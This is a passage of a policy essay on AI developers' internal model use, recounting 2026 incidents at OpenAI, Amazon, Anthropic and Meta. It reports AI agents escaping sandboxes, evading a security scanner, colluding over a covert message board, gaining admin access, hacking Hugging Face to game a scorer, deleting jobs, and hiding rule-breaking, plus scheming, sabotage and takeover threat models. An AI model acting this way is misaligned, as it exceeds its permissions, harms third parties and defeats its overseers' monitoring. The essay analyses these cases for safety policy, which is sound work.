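The law is harder to rule out as a reason for these safeguards. California's SB 53 makes developers follow the safety plans they publish, and OpenAI's plan calls for safeguards against misbehaving models once a model's hacking abilities reach a "high" level. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its first such model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law, and that its plan required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Nolan (2026)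 describes the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

OpenAI announced the monitor a month after the accusation but had been running it since about October 2025. The accusation might therefore explain the announcement, but not the monitor itself. California had passed the law by then, though it had not yet taken effect, so OpenAI could have been preparing for it. OpenAI probably also believed the monitoring was worthwhile, since it wants similar monitoring to become standard across the industry, and a company concerned only with its own systems would have no need to persuade its rivals.

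The monitor uses computing power, but it doesn't slow OpenAI's staff down, because it reviews a session only after the work is finished. That makes it weaker evidence of discipline than a safeguard that does slow people down. It also can't prevent harm that an agent does during a session, to OpenAI or anyone else. Customers benefit only if what OpenAI learns from the monitor leads to changes in the models they use.

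### A model that OpenAI took back from its staff

A later episode at OpenAI comes closer to the convincing case described at the start, in which an unreleased model causes trouble at its developer and the developer makes a real sacrifice to prevent more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concerns a general-purpose model that was built to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests hadn't revealed.

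Earlier models would stop and go back to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way out. In one case it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to report its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its entry on GitHub.

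OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. The harm was small and fell mostly on OpenAI, which had given a research result to its competitors. But nobody could make the result secret again, and the same would be true of a leaked password or a customer's private data.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was no longer enough, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to something nobody would have approved.

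OpenAI then stopped staff from using the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session in real time and can pause the session until the user has looked at what the model is doing. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

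OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed in the replay to be of low severity, though not everyone would agree. In one case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and failed only because the command timed out. In another, it looked through other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees.

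The pause is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's record that problems in its own use of AI make it more careful. OpenAI went without a very capable model for a while, then accepted a monitor that interrupted people. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions without weakening the protection. SB 53 requires a plan for managing internal risks, but it doesn't require a company to take a model away from its researchers.

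Some of the response is ordinary product development, however. OpenAI presents the episode as a lesson for future releases, and customers would also want an agent that remembers its instructions. Pausing was probably fairly easy too, because only a limited number of people had access. Taking away a model that every department used would have been much harder. OpenAI didn't say how long the pause lasted or what work it held up.

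The evidence that real work revealed the problem is also weaker than OpenAI suggests. The GitHub post happened during what OpenAI calls an internal evaluation, and the attempt to get private solutions sounds like it happened during one too. The exploration of other employees' machines looks more like a fault from everyday work. Either way, OpenAI learned about these faults by letting the model run for a long time on difficult problems, which its standard tests hadn't done.

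OpenAI published its account in the same week that it disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face, so it had a reason to show that it was handling such problems well. Outsiders may benefit from the training if OpenAI uses it in the models it sells. The monitor could also protect them from OpenAI's internal agents, but only in sessions it covers.

### Amazon and its coding tool

Amazon's experience is closer to an ordinary engineering accident, but Amazon disputes how far AI was to blame. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption the previous December to a system used by customers of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. According to The Standard, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI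 tools* reports that the Financial Times had four sources and that the interruption mainly affected China.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error. It said someone had set the access permissions wrongly, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or without one. It also said that the interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The newspaper had also reported a second outage linked to Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon said that outage never happened.

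Amazon added what it called numerous safeguards, including a rule that a colleague must review access to live systems. These reviews take up engineers' time. Amazon described the safeguards only a day after the story was reported, so it had probably introduced them before then.

Amazon's response is clear evidence that reliance on AI made it more careful only if the Financial Times is right about the cause and Amazon is right about the customers. If Amazon is right that no customer complained, it was probably acting mainly for its own reasons rather than under customer pressure. But on Amazon's account the fault was in the permissions, so it was fixing a general weakness in how it worked. If the Financial Times is right, the AI tool was at fault, but customers lost a service for 13 hours, which gave Amazon an ordinary commercial reason to act.

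In March, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. A briefing note for a meeting about the outages listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) reports that a reference to AI-assisted changes disappeared from an internal document before the meeting. The executive in charge promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

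Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon updated its guidance to staff but denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI.

Amazon lost orders and revenue in these outages, and its reputation was damaged, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. But nearly all of that harm came through customers, so any retailer whose site kept failing would have had much the same reason to act, whether it made its own AI tools or bought them.

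The safeguards benefit shoppers and cloud customers, because a mistake in Amazon's systems quickly affects them too. They don't help another company that uses Kiro on its own systems, unless it also has a colleague check the work. The trouble with Kiro didn't lead Amazon to back away from AI coding. Gizmodo reports that Amazon's managers had been urging engineers to choose Kiro over rival tools that some engineers preferred, and had set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

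### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic added a safeguard before its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had caused any trouble when staff used it. Previously, the company had let staff use a new model as soon as tests run during training suggested that it was ready. Because Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before staff could use it as an agent. According to the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, Anthropic was worried that a misaligned model might use its access to the company's systems to work against the company.

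Only a small group had access during those 24 hours. Specialists ran about a dozen sets of checks at once. They replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the files needed to run a copy of it) or the company's most important encryption keys. It refused, even under pressure. The reviewers found no sign of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. They also found that the model was better than its predecessor at doing things without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it hadn't. Research leaders reviewed the findings before allowing wider use.

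Anthropic's review supports the claim about motive better than anything OpenAI or Amazon did, because Anthropic was guarding against a disaster it had never seen and named its own interests as the reason. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important detail that others had overlooked.

The review also took only one day, whereas staff then had the model for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. But the review missed the worst problems. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test that was no longer useful, and it stopped all similar tests running at the company. In another, it published internal material on a public website against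 the user's wishes. Very rarely, some early versions also broke rules and tried to hide it.

Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky these versions were when it gave them to staff. The review focused on blatant failures, and its automated tests couldn't easily imitate the long sessions in which the worst behaviour appeared. A small testing group also couldn't try the model on as many kinds of work as the whole company would. Outside partners who tried the model on a small scale reported no serious incidents of this kind, so heavy internal use seems to have exposed faults that the tests and a small group of customers missed.

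Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response, and the final version behaved much better. Outsiders benefited in this case because the version customers received included these changes. Anthropic also warned customers not to use the model where a reckless action could do lasting harm. It plans to repeat the review for future models, with more tests that resemble real work.

Anthropic argues that everyday use keeps its staff careful because they know that the model writes insecure code and overstates research results, which gives them a reason to check its work. But it also warns in the system card that people have a natural incentive to watch more capable models less closely. Both are probably true. An engineer who recently caught a mistake will check the model's work, but after a month without mistakes, checking may start to seem like a waste of time.

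Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also suggests that the company worries about more than everyday losses. An older Claude model checks most of the staff's work with agents, and researchers read around 50 of the most worrying sessions each week. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from the company's computers. The monitor flagged both incidents, but a second filter kept them from the researchers, probably because it gave priority to signs of greater danger. A company concerned mainly with lost work would surely have wanted to hear about both. Conviction, or fear of a much larger disaster, explains that choice better than everyday losses from a faulty model do. SB 53's rules on catastrophic risk, which were already in force, may also have contributed.

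Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring and security, and wrote that this standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models. In April 2026 it judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". With a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its estimate from very low to low because of incidents in tests of hacking ability.

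### Whether to test a model before staff rely on it

OpenAI has twice reported that outside testers completed their safety tests only after broad internal deployment, when many teams already had the model for normal use. It gave this answer in November 2025 and again in the summer of 2026, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The survey is part of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety. A developer worried about its own exposure might be expected to test a model thoroughly before most of its staff use it.

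OpenAI changed its description of what it requires before broad internal use. In 2025, it wrote that models would need additional safeguards during development if they reached "Critical" capability, the top level in its framework, and that it had no such models. In 2026, it was concerned about models with "High" hacking ability, one level below. It said it was speeding up work on safeguards because such a model might sabotage its research or copy itself out of the company. It also cited its monitoring of coding agents.

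These are dangers to OpenAI itself, so the new answer fits the idea that exposure makes a developer careful. But the new answer also says that the danger arises in combination with other abilities, such as working alone for long periods, the condition OpenAI had relied on in its dispute with the Midas Project. The law may therefore have influenced the wording. The monitor was probably already running when OpenAI gave its 2025 answer, so OpenAI seems to have been doing more than it was willing to require of itself.

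One of the other companies in the 2025 survey had no formal rules for managing the risks of internal deployment, while another required the same effort as for a public release. In 2026, one company other than OpenAI reported that outsiders had finished testing before broad internal use.

The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers also need to learn from limited, closely monitored use. Anthropic's experience supports both views. Its review could have stopped a plainly dangerous model, but only weeks of real use revealed the worst behaviour. A developer can test a model first, then give it to a few people, and widen access only after dealing with the problems they find. That would delay the benefits for everyone else at the company, and the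 survey suggests that OpenAI's exposure hadn't made it accept a delay for outside tests by mid-2026.

Safeguards on staff's everyday work also leave gaps elsewhere. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, the founder of the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's models could now clearly work alone for long periods, and asked where the promised safeguards were (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI didn't answer specific questions about its safety framework, but said it was doing a thorough review and would publish what it learned.

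## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing damaged the company's own research systems and, a week later, broke into Hugging Face. This sequence lets us compare how OpenAI responded when only its own systems had been harmed with how it responded once another company had been harmed too. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August technical report, so they rest on the company's own account of its mistakes.

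### From the first signs to the outage

In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it never meant to release. Many of the training tasks were supposed to keep the agents isolated from one another and the internet. But the agents all got their software packages from one internal service, Artifactory, and on May 12 one of them used it to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, making the service an improvised message board. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed both an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

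Training continued and probably made the problem worse. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, and agents sometimes scored well by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. OpenAI later examined a training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the intrusion, and found that both this probing and unauthorised data sharing between agents had increased during the run.

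On June 26, agents took administrator control of Artifactory during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They advised that the test didn't need to stop.

The agents kept their access for another week. Late on July 4, their heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. When staff investigated on July 5, they found an administrator account that nobody had authorised and other signs that the agents had full control. On July 5 and 6, they rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential, blocked the weakness that had let the agents in, and reported that weakness to the software's maker. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8.

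### From the break-in to the shutdown

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On July 16 it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

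On July 19, another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over part of the company's research infrastructure, and the staff began stopping the test. On July 20, they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems, which is how OpenAI realised that it was probably responsible for that intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

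OpenAI blocked ExploitGym that day and announced its role on July 21. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the model most responsible, along with models derived from it. It found and shut down one more version from the same family on July 29.

The wider response included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for the latest models OpenAI planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). New monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models were using. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

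The intrusion was one cause of these measures, but OpenAI might have taken some of them without it because of Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had found that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's safety framework called for a pause in development. In August the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Eight days later, it described them as a response to both the intrusion and Astra.

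### Weaker safeguards inside than outside

The agents ran without many of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. After the intrusion, the company built an evaluation of how often a model working on ExploitGym would compromise systems outside its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the standing instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in production.

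This result is preliminary, and the word "can" suggests it may be a best case. OpenAI also attributes the drop to ChatGPT's setup in one place and to Codex's in another. But even a much smaller reduction would have mattered. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a 100-fold cut would have left about seven. The number might have been even lower, because many agents joined only after finding others already at work.

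OpenAI had a good reason to remove some protections, because it couldn't measure the most its models could do if a filter blocked every hacking attempt. But a monitor that only alerts people doesn't interfere with such a test. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its staff's coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring and now knows what to look for.

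OpenAI says it had concentrated on internal deployment and its most advanced training runs because it considered them the most dangerous. Capable models in those settings can have access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A badly behaved agent could also do OpenAI the most harm there, so the choice fits the idea that a developer takes care where its own work is exposed. The company seems to have trusted the sandbox to make the tests safe.

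The gap between internal and production safeguards is harder to reconcile with that idea. If OpenAI's own exposure were its main reason for care, the safeguards on its research systems should have been at least as strong as those in production. OpenAI seems to have built the stronger production safeguards more because of customers, the law and its reputation than because of its own exposure. Part of the difference is reasonable, because OpenAI has to guard against customers who misuse its models and can usually trust its own researchers. But the production setup also made the model itself less likely to break into other systems, and OpenAI needed that protection as much as anyone.

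### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

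Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They worked together to find ways to trick the program that scored the test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. The check they were trying to get past didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

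This corrected part of OpenAI's (2026) first announcement, which had said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. The difference matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the solutions more carefully wouldn't stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 full transcripts and let its researchers answer their questions, but the investigators couldn't run the main model, which the company had restricted access to. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

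They needed that access because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI also set the scope of the outside investigation. It covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the signs in May and the later damage to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. The investigation therefore offers strong evidence about what the agents did, but almost none about why staff let the test continue in June or what their managers knew in July.

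### Why the first repair was so limited

The simplest explanation is that the early damage didn't hurt OpenAI enough. The company briefly lost an internal service, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests. It kept running the model that had exploited those weaknesses, although a model that has learned to look for a way out will probably look for another.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down the model and delayed some of its most important research. By then it was also under outside pressure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that other AI executives were demanding details, and ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences. The contrast with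 early July suggests that harm to another company, and the resulting publicity, influenced OpenAI much more than harm to itself.

But the harm to OpenAI had grown too. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys. Staff began stopping the test that day, before they knew of any connection with Hugging Face, so serious damage to OpenAI's own systems was enough to make them stop it. It's impossible to tell whether the company would also have shut down the model and paused training if no outsider had been harmed.

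OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They may have thought they were fixing an ordinary security hole, not dealing with agents working together against their restrictions. That is plausible, but it doesn't excuse the company, because one team had seen the message board in use in May and the staff on call had recognised it on June 27. The unauthorised administrator account should have alarmed even someone who had never heard of the message board.

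OpenAI accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Forlini (2026) was harsher in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Before the full timeline was public, Forlini wrote that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of what its agents were doing, this cast doubt on its ability to monitor them responsibly.

People can also lack information because they have little motive to seek it, as may have been true of the New England bankers who had less to lose. OpenAI introduced clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, and on who can stop or restart a run, only after the intrusion.

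This was also a hacking test, in which staff expect a model to attack things, so an alert that would be shocking from a coding agent can look like a sign that the test is working. That expectation probably explains the decision on June 27 better than indifference does. No one's daily work depended on the agents' answers, so stopping the test would only have delayed some measurements.

The case is therefore weaker evidence about reliance than it first seems. It is still some evidence, because the agents damaged systems that OpenAI's research depended on, and the first signs appeared in training, which is central to its business. OpenAI had a selfish reason to look harder in early July. Most likely, different people saw different parts of the problem in a setting where attacks seemed normal, and the people in charge fixed only what they understood to be broken.

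### Comparison with the long-running model

OpenAI was more careful with its long-running model, which it took away from staff after the model got around its sandbox. When OpenAI described that episode on July 20, staff had already had the model back for several weeks, so the pause probably began in June or earlier. If so, by the time staff let ExploitGym continue on June 27, others at OpenAI had already decided that a model that got around its sandbox should be paused. The people handling the test don't seem to have learned that lesson.

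The difference may come from how OpenAI used the two models. Staff used the long-running model under monitoring. In ExploitGym, tens of thousands of agents ran automatically without those monitors, and no user was waiting for their work. A person who gives an agent a job is more likely to notice when it does something else.

This only weakly supports the claim that everyday use gives developers knowledge, because at least one of the long-running model's failures also happened during an evaluation. That model had also done less harm than the ExploitGym agents, which makes the weaker response to the agents harder to justify.

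### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all such tests the same day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 141,006 test runs, the company found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

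Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that ran the test environments. As at OpenAI, the models lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the models' actions. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

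Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. METR has agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is much better access than it had at OpenAI.

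Meta's public account was much shorter. According to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, the company said in August that a "misconfiguration" by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question the company's safeguards, including how it decides to reduce a model's protections for a test.

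Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures".

Anthropic ran its tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. This was sensible, but it meant that the models could harm outsiders without causing any trouble at Anthropic. The company didn't discover the January incident until August. OpenAI's agents set off an alarm by attacking OpenAI itself, and the company learned of its role within about a week of the break-in. Being attacked seems to have helped OpenAI discover the harm to others, although its incident was also much larger and Hugging Face had already made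 it public.

Anthropic had put security ahead of product work when it thought its own systems were in danger. In early April, it decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its staff's use of autonomous agents had outgrown the usual methods of controlling access and monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features until each team had met strict targets. The company also feared that outside attackers would target its new Mythos model, so reliance wasn't the only motive. But this is one of the clearest cases of a developer giving up something valuable because its own use of AI had made it more vulnerable.

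Anthropic also expanded its monitoring of the agents its staff use. After the incidents, it wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by other companies. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI's monitoring had much the same gap. Both companies had monitored the agents they used for their own work more closely than test agents whose protections they had deliberately removed.

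## What internal use adds to the risk, and who bears it

The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were being tested, and their developers had meant to keep them away from anything important. A model that staff rely on already has access to the developer's code, computers and research, which it needs to do its work. If it goes wrong, or if the wrong person gets hold of it, the damage could be much greater, and the developer may bear only a small part of it.

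### Why the same model is more dangerous inside the company

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a developer's own use of a model differs from its customers' use in three ways: the model may have weaker safeguards, staff have privileged access to it, and the company can use it for AI research. They work at or with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They had little public information about internal use, so much of their account is speculative.

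Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, but staff may work with a "helpful-only" version that does whatever they ask. Safeguards often make a model less useful, so a company is tempted to do without them when it trusts the users. Stix and colleagues also think companies have less incentive to make a model safe for their own staff than for customers, because customers affect their sales and reputation. We would expect the opposite if relying on their own models made developers more careful. Later events support both views. OpenAI took a misbehaving model away from its staff, but it also ran the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion without protections that its customers get.

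Privileged access lets staff use a model before outsiders can, and perhaps rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour. Models used internally usually have wider permissions too. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a customer's chatbot can't run code on the developer's servers, whereas an internal research model may be able to run code there and start training runs. Unless the developer prevents it, an internal model might be able to change its own training or the systems that oversee it.

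Using models for AI research can also shorten the time available for checking them. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. If using models for research lowered this to a ninth, a year's progress would take six months, since two threefold improvements make a ninefold one. Each new model could then speed up work on the next, leaving staff less time to examine each one. The example assumes that nothing else slows the research, which is doubtful when large experiments need scarce computing power.

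Testing a model just before public release comes too late for these risks. Crash tests before sale protect drivers because a car is mainly dangerous once customers have it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while still inside the company, and that developers should at least test it for dangerous capabilities before using it widely themselves.

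### A flawed model that shapes the next one

A misaligned model that helps train its successor might write some of the training code, generate some of the data and grade the new model's safety tests. It could then pass on its own goals through the data, or grade the new model more favorably than it deserves. Stix and colleagues worry most about *scheming*, in which a model secretly and strategically pursues misaligned goals while appearing to cooperate.

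They illustrate this with an invented case in which a developer tells a model to improve its AI research, and the model cuts the cost of training by two-thirds. The impressed developer gives it more computing power and independence. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow the work down, so the model quietly finds ways around them, and training rewards it for this because the research goes faster. Eventually the model is mainly gaining resources and avoiding oversight, and the original task hardly matters. The early steps are plausible, since OpenAI's training rewarded similar behaviour before the Hugging Face intrusion. The later steps require the developer to miss the pattern many times in a row.

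How much of the harm the developer bears depends on what the model sabotages. If it spoils experiments meant to make the next model more capable, the developer wastes computing power and falls behind its rivals, so it has a strong reason to look for the cause. If it spoils safety research, the next model may be just as capable, sell just as well and appear to have passed its tests. The developer loses nothing until the flaw causes an accident, and by then thousands of other organisations may be using the model. If people lost control of the model entirely, everyone would suffer, and the developer would bear only a tiny share of the harm.

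A developer's own exposure should therefore protect its products from sabotage much better than it protects its safety research. The developer could make up for this by having people repeat some safety experiments without the model's help, but that takes time and brings in no revenue.

### Models that guard the systems they run on

Developers also use their models to write security code and analyse the results of safety tests. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* warns that a model could exploit this role to escape from the company's computers. A reader of the post pointed out that AI models sometimes remove essential features from code they are trying to improve, so a model could delete a security check even if it wasn't scheming. Developers' monitors catch some of this behaviour, but they vary in quality, and agents or people can sometimes fool them.

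The post compares AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous germs. A car company can drive a faulty prototype around its own grounds without endangering anyone outside, but a laboratory that neglects its air pressure may let a germ out. The comparison also applies to who bears the harm. Laboratory staff are the first people a leak can infect, so they have a strong reason to check the seals. But if the germ spreads, nearly all the victims will be people outside the laboratory.

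A hole in an AI developer's security can let hackers in and let the developer's own agents damage its research. Much of the ordinary harm falls on the company itself, and its engineers or outside experts can find many of the holes if they look. Self-interest should therefore make developers fairly careful about security, as it seems to have done when Anthropic put security ahead of product work.

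A developer's self-interest works less well as a safeguard if an AI agent leaves the company's network without disrupting anything. The developer then has no outage to investigate and may learn of the problem only when a victim complains. Checking what leaves the network protects outsiders more than it protects the company, so a developer thinking only of itself would probably spend too little on it.

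### Stolen models

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitors. Stix and colleagues list foreign governments, terrorists and rival companies among the possible thieves, and add that an intruder might run hidden jobs on the developer's computers. Relying on the model internally probably makes theft easier, because more staff and AI agents need access to sensitive systems. Stopping internal use doesn't remove the danger because, as METR notes, someone can steal the weights for as long as they exist.

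A developer may lose a lead it spent years building if a rival steals its model. But if criminals steal the model and use it to hack hospitals, the developer may lose hardly any sales, while the hospitals and their patients bear most of the harm. The same security keeps out both rivals and criminals, so the public benefits from the company's wish to protect its secrets.

But the company will pay only for as much security as those secrets are worth to it, which may not be enough to stop a government's spies. Its interest in protecting a model will also fade as newer ones replace it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after it loses its commercial value, so the developer may protect it less well than the public would want.

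### Insiders with a private model

A coup normally needs many people to take part, and some of them may refuse or talk. Stix and colleagues describe how a powerful private model could make those people unnecessary. In their scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and use it to write persuasive messages, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes. Outsiders might notice nothing, because a company can improve its software without building a new data centre. Power could also shift without a plot, if a government came to depend on one company's models for its most important decisions.

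Their closest real example is much smaller. They cite 2025 reports that xAI's Grok 3 at one point had an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Grok was a public product, so outsiders had some chance of noticing. They would have much less chance with a model only a few executives could use.

People who seize power gain from the harm they do to everyone else, so their share of the harm is effectively negative. Relying on the model only gives them a better tool. By contrast, the company's board, shareholders and other staff would lose a great deal from a scandal, let alone a failed coup, so they have a selfish reason to limit who can use the strongest models and to keep records of what those people do. Stix and colleagues recommend such limits, along with a separate board to oversee internal deployment, but these measures won't help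 if the company's leaders can switch them off.

### What METR found at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how close some of these dangers are. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

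METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very robust. The agents couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. They were poor at stealth and at predicting what an opponent would do. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. But on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work, or to look as though they had.

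Developers have a clear reason to fix that kind of cheating, because an engineer who believes a false report of success will waste time on it. A small rogue deployment would also hurt the developer first, because it would run on the developer's computers. The danger to everyone else would grow as rogue deployments became harder to shut down, and METR expected such resilient deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR's assessment ended in mid-March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so it probably understates what agents could do by the end of the year.

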